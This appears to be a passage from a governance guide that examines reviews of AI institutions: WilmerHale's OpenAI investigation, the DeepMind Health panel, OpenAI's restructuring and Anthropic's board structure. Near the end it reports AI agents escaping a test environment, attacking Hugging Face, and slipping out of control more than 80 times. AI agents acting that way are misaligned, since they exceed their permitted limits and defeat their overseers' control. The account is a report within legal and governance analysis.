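The repeat visits are harder to copy. A pollution reading has a right answer that a second team with the same equipment can find, but no instrument can measure whether a board is too weak. Some findings in a governance review are factual, such as who can remove a director, how many votes an amendment needs, and whether a veto ever expires. A second lawyer could check a sample of these against the documents. The rest is judgement, and a fund that paid reviewers for agreeing with one another would mostly get conventional opinions.

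Random assignment also requires many reviewers and many institutions to review. Gujarat had dozens of interchangeable audit firms and hundreds of factories. There are only a handful of large AI companies, and a body choosing their reviewers would have to check each candidate's past employers and investments individually.

Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in other industries or countries. The new arrangement also did nothing about the factories that filed no audit, roughly three in ten in both groups. The factories already faced a regulator that could close them down, which many AI institutions do not.

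### WilmerHale's review of the OpenAI crisis

OpenAI's new board formed a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee the review it had promised after Sam Altman's return. Neither had taken part in Altman's dismissal. They interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, as Taylor announced on December 8.

An exhibit at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed how Bret Taylor and Larry Summers became directors of the company. On November 21, 2023, Sam Altman exchanged texts with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and two other Microsoft executives about who should sit on a new board. According to GeekWire, Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and Adam D'Angelo, and said he would return as chief executive but not as a director. Microsoft's president called Summers too risky, and Altman replied that he would accept Summers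 to save the company. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions.

The old directors also had to agree to the settlement, so Altman did not appoint his own investigators. But he was the main subject of the review, and he had proposed both of the people who commissioned it.

The reviewers' access was the strongest part of the arrangement. WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. Its review was mainly a misconduct investigation into the events around the dismissal, but it also covered governance problems that people had raised with the old board or that the firm noticed itself. The published findings don't address whether the board's powers would work better in a second crisis.

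In March 2024, OpenAI released a summary of about 400 words, written in the name of the committee, not the law firm, WilmerHale. The firm had found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the board did not act out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The old directors moved quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to answer. WilmerHale found that they acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The committee recommended that the board stand by Altman's return, and he regained his board seat.

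The committee did not explain what Altman had done to lose the board's trust. Fortune (2024) quoted the line about a breakdown in trust and had to take the background from the old board's statements the previous November. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's announcement, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, accurately described the directors' reasons. That finding covers only what the directors believed and does not establish whether they were right.

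The board announced several governance changes on the same day, including new committees, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for staff. It did not say whether any of them came from WilmerHale's work.

Two years later OpenAI tried to use the review in court. Musk asked the judge to exclude it, arguing in part that OpenAI had disclosed some privileged material and withheld the rest. (Privilege is a client's right to keep communications with its lawyers confidential.) *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, let witnesses testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal. But they could not tell the jury that a well-known firm had conducted an independent investigation and that OpenAI had relied on it. The judge reasoned that testing that statement would require "a mini-trial on the investigation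 itself". The judge also excluded the press release announcing the results.

This was a ruling about evidence, and the judge did not find that WilmerHale had been biased. The jury found for OpenAI anyway. But the ruling shows that, because the review was confidential, OpenAI could not use it to support its position in front of people who had no way to test it. The review may have been thorough as private advice to two new directors deciding about a chief executive, and company law often accepts committees of this kind for that purpose. But outsiders who wanted to know whether the decision was right learned little from it.

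### The DeepMind Health panel

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, started a health unit in February 2016 and announced a panel of nine outside reviewers at the same time. The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. DeepMind had developed it with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, using patients' records. Many people disliked a Google company holding those records.

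DeepMind gave its health review panel far more freedom than OpenAI gave WilmerHale. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) reported that members had £50,000 a year to spend as they liked, had their own secretariat and could hire any expert without asking. They chose their own subjects, signed no secrecy agreements and could talk to the press freely. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who set up the panel, admitted that the company's lawyers had needed some persuading.

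DeepMind chose the members. Suleyman wrote that he hadn't known any of them beforehand and had looked for people who would "yell at us". The first chair was Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament.

The panel got results on specific, fixable matters. It commissioned security tests that found minor weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, and was satisfied with the company's response a year later. It asked the company to publish its contracts with public bodies, and the company put later agreements with hospitals online. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out twelve principles, including reasonable profits and support for competition, and the company agreed to let the panel judge it against them every year.

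There was less progress on the question that worried the public most, the relationship with Google. The panel complained in both 2017 and 2018 that the company was failing to explain it.

Good access also didn't guarantee understanding. Quartz reported in 2017 that the panel's members seemed unsure how DeepMind applied AI to health data, even though they could see the company's systems and question its staff. (Streams used no AI at the time.) In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, a public regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind patients' details to test Streams. A legal opinion commissioned by the panel agreed with the Commissioner on DeepMind's role, but the panel had no power to make a ruling.

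The panel's terms changed in 2018. Members had worked unpaid as a mark of independence, but as the workload grew they proposed a fee of £6,157 a year. The chair and a company representative would nominate new members, and DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. The company also asked for five working days' notice before the panel published anything outside its annual report, so that the company could respond. The panel accepted all of this. Each change was reasonable, and unpaid work tends to limit a panel to people who can afford it, but the company now paid its reviewers and formally controlled who would join them.

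The panel's end came that November, five months after its second report, for reasons unrelated to these terms. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would move to Google. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had been set up for DeepMind Health as a British entity and was unlikely to suit a global effort. The following April, Google was reportedly disbanding it. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, which relied on The Wall Street Journal, reported that members had questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google.

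There is no public evidence that the company closed the panel because the panel had criticized it. The company moved the business to Google without moving the panel too. The members' rights rested on a simple pledge between them and DeepMind Health, and nobody else had promised to keep the panel going. The hospitals could perhaps have prevented this by writing the panel into their contracts for Streams, which would have given them grounds to object when Google took over.

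### Six kinds of power

An independent reviewer can reach an honest conclusion and still change nothing. The powers that might stand behind a review fall into a rough order, according to how hard a founder would find it to ignore them:

1. Advice. The founder reads the report and decides what to do.
2. Publication. Staff, customers, journalists and regulators read it too, and may act.
3. A condition on funding. A funder withholds money until the institution changes its rules.
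4. Approval or non-objection. An institution can't safely complete a transaction until an official agrees not to oppose it, which usually means accepting conditions.
5. A licence. The institution needs continuing permission to operate, so the official keeps some leverage after the transaction closes.
6. A court order. A judge can compel the institution to act, and in some cases remove the people running it.

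Which source of power is strongest depends on the circumstances. A damaging front-page report, for example, is stronger than a condition set by one of twenty small donors. Courts have the greatest power over any single decision, but they can act only if somebody brings a case, and cases are slow. Musk, who wanted the court to remove Altman as chief executive (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), filed his case in 2024 and lost it in May 2026.

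A non-objection also has limits, because a founder who satisfies one official may still have to satisfy a court. In the same case, the judge would not let OpenAI's witnesses tell the jury that two attorneys general had declined to oppose its restructuring. The judge pointed out that the company's agreement with California provided that it would have "no impact on any other case".

Reviewers with little power of their own can still have influence if another body acts on their findings. The Gujarat auditors could only report, and it was the pollution control board that punished factories. Its files recorded thousands of actions against the factories in the study, from warning letters to orders cutting off the electricity. The board kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and those factories cut their pollution most. Accurate audits seem to have changed the factories'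 behaviour because the owners expected the board to use them.

A governance reviewer who can publish findings but cannot force the institution to act on them should ask, before starting, who will read the report and what those readers can do. The answer varies a great deal among AI institutions.

### Which powers reach which AI institutions

| Source of power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Alan Turing Institute |
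|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity law | Yes, through its nonprofit foundation | No | No | Yes |
| Public funder's conditions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Shareholder suits over a PBC's balance of interests | Holders of 2% of the shares | Holders of 2%, or of $2 million in shares if that is less | No | No |
| Securities disclosure | Once it sells shares to the public | Yes | Only as part of Alphabet | No |
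| California's SB 53 | Yes, on safety | Yes, on safety | Yes, on safety | No |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Signed | Signed | Signed by Google | No |

Charity law allows the closest scrutiny of governance, because officials can ask whether an institution's structure still serves its purpose. In the United States, state attorneys general do this, which is how those of Delaware and California came to negotiate over OpenAI's design in 2025. British regulators have something close to a licensing power, because an institution that does not change its rules can lose its charitable status, as Scottish Natural Heritage did in 2007. The Turing Institute is also a charity, but the more immediate pressure on it has come from its public funder. A charity regulator usually steps in when trustees may have broken their duties, while a funder can ask for changes whenever a grant comes up for renewal.

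Even at OpenAI, outsiders see little of how the foundation uses its powers. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their larger shareholders can sue over how they balance profit and the public interest. While OpenAI remains private, shareholders need at least a 2% stake, alone or together, to bring such a case. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion. The OpenAI foundation qualifies, with 26%, but it appoints the directors it would be suing. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so $2 million worth is enough. Many investment funds hold that much, but their managers have little reason to sue a company for favoring profit over the public interest.

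Securities law works mainly through publication. When a company offers shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors can sue over false statements in it. The front page alone of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, including the single share that gives the seven co-founders their majority of the general vote through a company they own. Such disclosure greatly helps anyone reviewing the design of the company's governance.

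But the SEC does not judge whether the design is good. The same page carries the standard warning that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "approved or disapproved of these securities" or vouched for the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The SEC's staff can press a company to explain its structure more clearly, but a company that honestly discloses that its founders can outvote everyone else has done what the law requires.

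Disclosure can also omit what a reviewer most wants to know. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic's executives defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model.

Nasdaq normally requires most of a company's directors to be independent, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors, from several of its governance rules. Anthropic counts as a controlled company, though the exemption may not matter in practice because trustees appoint a majority of its directors. In general, it is odd that founders who keep majority control are subject to fewer of the exchange's governance rules.

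California's SB 53, like the EU code, is specifically about AI. As enacted in 2025, it obliges the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance practices meant to ensure they follow it. A developer that wrote a weak framework and followed it would be fairly safe legally, because the law has more force against broken commitments. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on the danger of losing control of an AI system. The Midas Project can complain, but only the state attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for each violation.

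The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding and which the European Commission can enforce with fines. Signatories to the safety chapter must assign responsibility for serious risks within the company, up to board level, but they don't have to show that the people responsible could resist a founder who wanted to overrule them. The code also has gaps in the areas it covers. It sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026), these did not cover the kind of event that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026, which involved a German wiki. OpenAI promised to produce its own disclosure framework.

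SB 53 and the code deal with what a company does about dangerous models, and they address governance only as a means to that end. Neither requires a developer to obtain a licence or gives an official the right to approve or reject a company's board structure, share classes or succession plans.

An institution can fill some of the gap by contract. A founder could pay a reviewer's fee into a separate account, give up any say over the report, and promise a third party, such as a major customer or a grant-maker, that the review will continue if the business changes hands. The third party could then sue if the founder broke the promise. Such a contract would have protected the DeepMind panel better than a pledge did. But it is voluntary, and founders with the most to hide are the least likely to agree to it.

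No public body currently has the job of deciding whether Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's governance suits its purpose. Officials could question OpenAI's design in 2025 largely because its founders had chosen to set it up as a charity in 2015.

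## Testing the legal form: OpenAI's restructuring before two attorneys general

OpenAI was founded as a charity. When it sought a different legal form nine years later, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop it. They examined the plan for more than a year, and in October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a much altered version.

### Four questions to ask of a legal form

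Who can go to court if the institution abandons its purpose? Who can rewrite the purpose? Who gets the money if somebody buys the institution or its assets? Can the founder later turn it into a different kind of institution?

The answers matter most once the institution is valuable. Suppose the software that the Lund Institute uses to test AI models is now worth $50 million, and Maria Lund wants to sell it. If the institute is a charity, the money must stay in charitable use, and the attorney general can sue if it ends up with Lund. If the institute is a PBC and Lund owns all the shares, she can sell the software, pay herself the proceeds and remove the public benefit from the founding certificate. Nobody outside the company could sue to defend its purpose.

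The table compares five forms. Details vary between countries, and an institution's own rules can make any of these answers stricter.

| Legal form | Who can enforce the purpose | Who can change it | Who gets the money on a sale | Can the founder convert it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | An attorney general or charity regulator | The board or members, often with official consent | The charity, or another charity | Only if the value stays in charitable use |
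| PBC | Larger shareholders | The board and a majority of shareholder votes | The shareholders | Yes, with enough votes |
| Charity controlling a PBC | An attorney general for the charity, larger shareholders for the PBC | The charity's board, if it has a right of consent | All shareholders, including the charity | Only if the charity's board agrees |
| Company limited by guarantee | Its members, and a regulator if it is also a charity | The members, by a 75% vote in Britain | Whoever the company's articles name | Yes, if the founder controls the membership |
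| Foundation-owned company | A foundation regulator, where one exists | The foundation's board, within the foundation's own rules | The foundation and any other shareholders | Only through the foundation's board |

A company limited by guarantee has no shareholders. It has members, who promise a small sum towards its debts if it fails but own no stake they could sell. Adrian Tate and Christian Stadler, writing for Warwick Business School after OpenAI's 2023 crisis, recommended this form for AI companies because no investor can buy control of one. Their examples are the health insurer Bupa and the technology firm n2 Group. Tate has an interest in the second, since he runs the Numerical Algorithms Group, whose software library n2 Group owns. They concede that the form works only if the members are impartial. As the sole member of its sports charity, Fife Council could rewrite the charity's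 rules.

A foundation-owned company is usually an ordinary business in which a foundation holds most of the votes, as at the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. The arrangement resembles a charity controlling a PBC, except that the company does not need a stated public purpose.

Tate and Stadler say little about funding, the main difficulty with their proposal. A company limited by guarantee can borrow and accept grants but, like a charity, can't sell shares. OpenAI's leaders wanted a new legal form because they needed to raise more capital than almost any company had before.

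### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019, investors accepted that the nonprofit's duty to the mission came before any duty to make a profit. The earliest investors could earn at most 100 times their investment. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, gives the company's reasons for abandoning this arrangement. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Rivals such as Google and Meta were spending tens of billions of dollars a year. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer ordinary shares, and those who did invest made it a condition that the structure change soon.

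Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after learning of a plan to convert OpenAI. OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit, and in that state the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries were "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes. Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. California supervises charities that hold assets there, wherever they are incorporated, so its attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran a parallel investigation. The two offices coordinated their work.

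OpenAI published its plan in December 2024. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC but have no more say than any other minority shareholder.

This plan did badly on all four questions. Only large shareholders could have enforced the company's purpose, and they would also have controlled any change to it. If the company had been sold, the nonprofit would have received only its minority share. The conversion would have been complete, and the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their authority over the business, because they supervise charities, not PBCs.

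Few outsiders could challenge the plan in court. Elon Musk asked California for permission to sue on the state's behalf, and Bonta's office refused. Other opponents could only try to persuade the attorneys general, as two campaigns did in April 2025. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* describes the first, a petition from more than fifty organizations. The petition asked Bonta to halt the conversion until he had calculated the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to hand that value to independent nonprofits.

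The petitioners had a precedent in Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, the insurer eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

The second campaign, Not For Private Gain, brought together former OpenAI employees, lawyers and AI policy groups. It focused more on control of the company than on money. The two aims conflict to some extent, because an independent charity that had received OpenAI's wealth would be free of the company's influence but would have no say over what the company built.

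### The change of plan in May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC with ordinary shares and no caps on profit, but the nonprofit would appoint its directors and could remove them, and a change of mission or a sale would require the nonprofit's consent.

The letter to Bonta followed ten days later. It called the petition's central claim, that OpenAI was converting to a for-profit, "just not true". It argued that the nonprofit would stay in charge, so there was no conversion and no need to value its assets as if it were selling them. It said the company had paid fair value, based on an independent valuation, for the assets it took over from the nonprofit in 2019. The letter also argued that the Blue Cross precedent was irrelevant because California had special statutes for nonprofit health providers.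 As an example of another charity with a commercial arm, it cited the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes Firefox.

The legal point about health providers is serious, and OpenAI had good evidence that investors disliked its structure. But the petition was dated April 9, when the December plan was still OpenAI's public position, so the letter rebutted an attack on a plan the company had since dropped. The Mozilla comparison is also weak, because Mozilla has no outside investors whose interests its foundation must weigh against the mission.

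The Delaware Department of Justice says the change came after "engagement and prompting" by Attorneys General Jennings and Bonta, and OpenAI says its board decided after talking to civic leaders and to the two offices. OpenAI was also under pressure from Musk, who was suing it and had bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. But the attorneys general probably had the most leverage, because investors had made their money conditional on a quick restructuring and a court challenge from either state could have delayed it for years.

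The review continued for another five months and covered safety as well as corporate structure. In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, the two attorneys general warned OpenAI's board that it had to do better on safety. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) quotes their argument that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission". No official could have made this argument to Google's directors, because Google has no charitable mission.

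### The terms of the California memorandum

Jennings issued a statement of no objection on October 28, 2025. Bonta had settled with the company a day earlier in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a six-page agreement whose main terms match Delaware's. Its most important provisions for the legal form are these:

- **Control shares (paragraph 2).** The nonprofit holds a special class of stock, Class N, that gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give these shares up.
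- **Identical mission (paragraphs 3 to 6).** The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit and must publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, as its guide to carrying it out. The nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the mission and to the public.
- **Consent rights (paragraph 7).** The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, create other shares that can elect directors (with some exceptions), or weaken the rights of Class N.
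- **Services (paragraph 13).** The PBC must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and staff, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- **Reports and meetings (paragraphs 17 and 18).** The PBC reports publicly on its mission at least once a year. Members of a nonprofit board committee are available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC every quarter.
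- **Notice (paragraph 19).** The nonprofit must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a serious cut in the rights of Class N, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- **Experts (paragraph 20).** The attorney general may hire experts to review any such proposal, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs. If the notice leaves out material facts, the 21 days do not start.

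Separate paragraphs keep the nonprofit's safety committee in place, with the power to halt a release, and set rules for directors who serve on both boards.

The memorandum addresses the question of conversion well. The people who run the PBC can't change its mission or sell it on their own, and if the nonprofit's board approved either step, the attorney general would hear about it in time to seek a court order. Paragraph 20 also sets out a sensible way to pay for a review, because the attorney general chooses the experts and the institution pays whatever they conclude.

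But the attorney general gets only notice. If Bonta objects to a proposed sale, he can't veto it and would have to persuade a judge within about three weeks. The drafting also has a gap, because the nonprofit could surrender its Class N shares without amending anything. That would presumably count as a change of control and so require notice, but the memorandum doesn't define the term.

The identical-mission clause protects the wording of the mission as it stood in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation in October 2025, whatever its content. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year later, says that OpenAI quietly dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. If so, the memorandum helps to preserve a mission statement without those references.

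One group of terms has little to do with OpenAI's mission. The opening pages of the memorandum praise the company's jobs and its "over a billion dollars" of yearly economic benefit to California, and the first paragraph keeps both headquarters in the state. Bonta listed this commitment among his achievements when he announced the deal in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI could not appoint, pay or dismiss him, so he was independent of the founders, but he had interests of his own, because an official who wants a company to stay in the state has a reason not to push it too hard.

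### Reliance on OpenAI's information

Under paragraph 22, Bonta's promise not to object depends on the documents and statements OpenAI gave him, including the statement that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. The promise lapses if OpenAI left out material facts. Under paragraph 28, he is "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI told him and reserves all his rights.

Clauses like these are common in settlements and protect the official, who can reopen the matter if OpenAI misled him. Delaware had its own lawyers and bankers, and Bonta said his office had investigated for a year and a half, so the clauses don't mean that the states checked nothing. But neither state published the evidence. Delaware's announcement names Moelis without giving its valuation, so outsiders can't judge whether the nonprofit got a fair price.

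The right to reopen the deal may also be less useful than it seems. A year later, new investors would have bought shares on the new terms and employees would have been paid in shares. A court would be reluctant to undo those transactions over an omitted document.

### What the review changed

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares OpenAI's new structure with the old one and with the company's first restructuring plan. The table is based on that analysis.

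| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Manages it | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and can block decisions on safety and security |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Broad, through the nonprofit | Almost none | Narrower, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the two agreements |
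| Nonprofit governs artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, or $130 billion, plus a warrant |

(OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A warrant is a right to more shares later, in this case if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.)

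The gains came in two stages. By May 2025 OpenAI had conceded the power to appoint directors and the main consent rights, but its letter that month described a PBC whose directors would balance the mission against shareholders' interests, with no exception for safety. By October the directors had to consider only the mission when they made safety and security decisions. The later months of the review also produced the notice period, the regular meetings and the public reports. An official who had accepted the May terms would have missed the concession that Not For Private Gain (2026) still regarded as the most important one in September 2026.

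The rise in the nonprofit's stake from $30 billion to $130 billion reflects both the company's growing value and a larger share. With its earlier 9–19% share, the nonprofit would have held between $45 billion and $95 billion at the October valuation of $500 billion. In return for the larger share, it gave up all profits above the caps. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of the caps or of the warrant, so outsiders can't tell whether the nonprofit gained or lost from the exchange.

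Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Commercial interests can now outweigh the mission in decisions that aren't about safety or security, such as what the company lobbies for. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, but the promise isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it doesn't legally bind the company. The group also worried that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for rapid growth when caution might serve the public better.

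The group thought the attorneys general had lost some oversight authority but might use what remained more actively, because OpenAI now had specific promises to keep and regular meetings to attend. The group urged the attorneys general not to rely on OpenAI's statements that it was complying.

Other critics thought the officials had approved the wrong structure. The petitioners' coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, had wanted the nonprofit's wealth under independent control, but nearly the same people would sit on the boards of the nonprofit and the company. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters. Bell also feared that other start-ups would copy OpenAI to avoid tax. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, was more open-minded. He thought the deal planned a fairly active role for the nonprofit's safety committee, and that the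 committee's value would depend on who served on it.

Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the restructuring a "hastily arranged deal" that could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The claim of haste is hard to reconcile with a review that had lasted more than a year.

These critics disagree largely about whether a charity can control a company when the same people run both. If it can't, the petitioners were right to ask for a payment to independent charities, and the consent rights in paragraph 7 amount to directors asking themselves for permission. If it can, the review preserved control that such a payment would have given up. The legal form alone can't settle this, because it gives the nonprofit's board powers without determining how the directors will use them.

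### From the agreement to a lawsuit

In the first year, OpenAI complied with the terms that are easiest to check. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that it met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, including a deadline for appointing another director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, but argues that the company ignored their intent. The assessment is sometimes unfair. For example, it criticizes the foundation for not staffing and resourcing its safety committee properly, which it treats as a breach of the memorandum, but the memorandum doesn't include that duty, which Not For Private Gain had recommended.

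In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to look at the deal again. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that the request followed a contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras, in which OpenAI executives held shares. The coalition also wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI has since filed confidentially for a listing. At the company's May 2026 valuation, each percentage point by which the nonprofit was underpaid would be worth about $8.5 billion, and the underpayment would be much harder to correct once the public owned shares.

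In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta opened an investigation, served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, and sued on November 16.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, and the PBC. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI had admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the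 suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The suit's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance. California could bring both against a company that had never been a charity, and neither rests on the restructuring agreement. There is no public sign that either attorney general has gone to court to enforce the 2025 agreements, or that any notice has been given under the 21-day clause.

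Bonta may have had practical reasons for this choice. The memorandum sets no penalties. To show that directors had put profit before the mission in a safety decision, he would need to know what they discussed. The memorandum doesn't require them to record their reasons, a requirement Not For Private Gain had sought from the attorneys general. A claim that OpenAI misled the public needs only its public statements and evidence of what it was actually doing.

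The penalties in the new suit are small, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants together would owe $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. The suit also asks the court to make the defendants surrender any profits from the alleged practices and to order changes to those practices. The orders would matter more to the public. Any penalty against the foundation would come out of charitable funds, which Bonta is responsible for protecting.

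The complaint also bears on the 2025 review's main weakness, its dependence on what OpenAI chose to provide. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, summarizes this as an accusation of obstruction. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has ruled on the claim. But in the memorandum, OpenAI had promised his office "timely information" and quarterly meetings with senior people at the company. Less than a year after the memorandum took effect, Bonta was using subpoenas to find out what had gone wrong, and by his account he still did not know.

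## Testing the board: who appoints, removes and overrules directors

The attorneys general left OpenAI's nonprofit with real powers over the company, but only the nonprofit's directors can use them. Whether they do will depend partly on who appointed them and who can remove them. A reviewer can use an institution's documents to map who holds which powers before any dispute has tested them.

### Drawing the map

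The map has a row for each board seat, or for each group of seats with the same rules. Its columns record who nominates a candidate, who appoints the director, who can remove them, and who fills a vacancy. The reviewer then asks who can change those rules, and whether anyone can overrule the board without replacing directors.

Different people often hold these powers. A founder with no right to appoint directors may still draw up the shortlist. Someone who can remove a director now usually has more influence over them than whoever originally appointed them. A group with a majority of one can lose that majority if one of its directors leaves and it is slow to fill the vacancy. The power to amend the rules matters most, because anyone who can do so alone can acquire all the other powers.

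Companies more often report how many of their directors are independent. The invented Lund Institute gets a perfect score on this measure because all seven of its directors are independent. But Maria Lund is the institute's only member, so her name appears in nearly every box on the map. The count also leaves out co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive.

### Anthropic's seats and shares

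Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 with a board of seven, and two control shares determine who sits on it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's purpose trust, holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which, according to Anthropic's prospectus, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

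| Seats | Who nominates | Who appoints | Who removes | Who fills a vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trust-elected directors | The trustees | The trustees, with a further approval for one seat | The trustees | The trustees |
| Three other directors | The board's nominating committee | The founders, through the general vote | The founders, through the general vote | The remaining directors, under Delaware's default rule |
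| Five trustees | The trustees, who must notify the nominating committee | The trustees, by majority vote | The trustees, by not renewing a one-year term | The trustees |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one of the trust's seats needs a further approval. This matters to a reviewer because, if the holder of that approval can refuse every candidate, the trust could end up with three directors out of six.

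A founder sits on the nominating committee, which appears in two rows of the table. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used its exemption from Nasdaq's independence rules to appoint Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, to the committee. The committee can't veto a new trustee, but she will learn who the trustees are considering before they appoint anyone.

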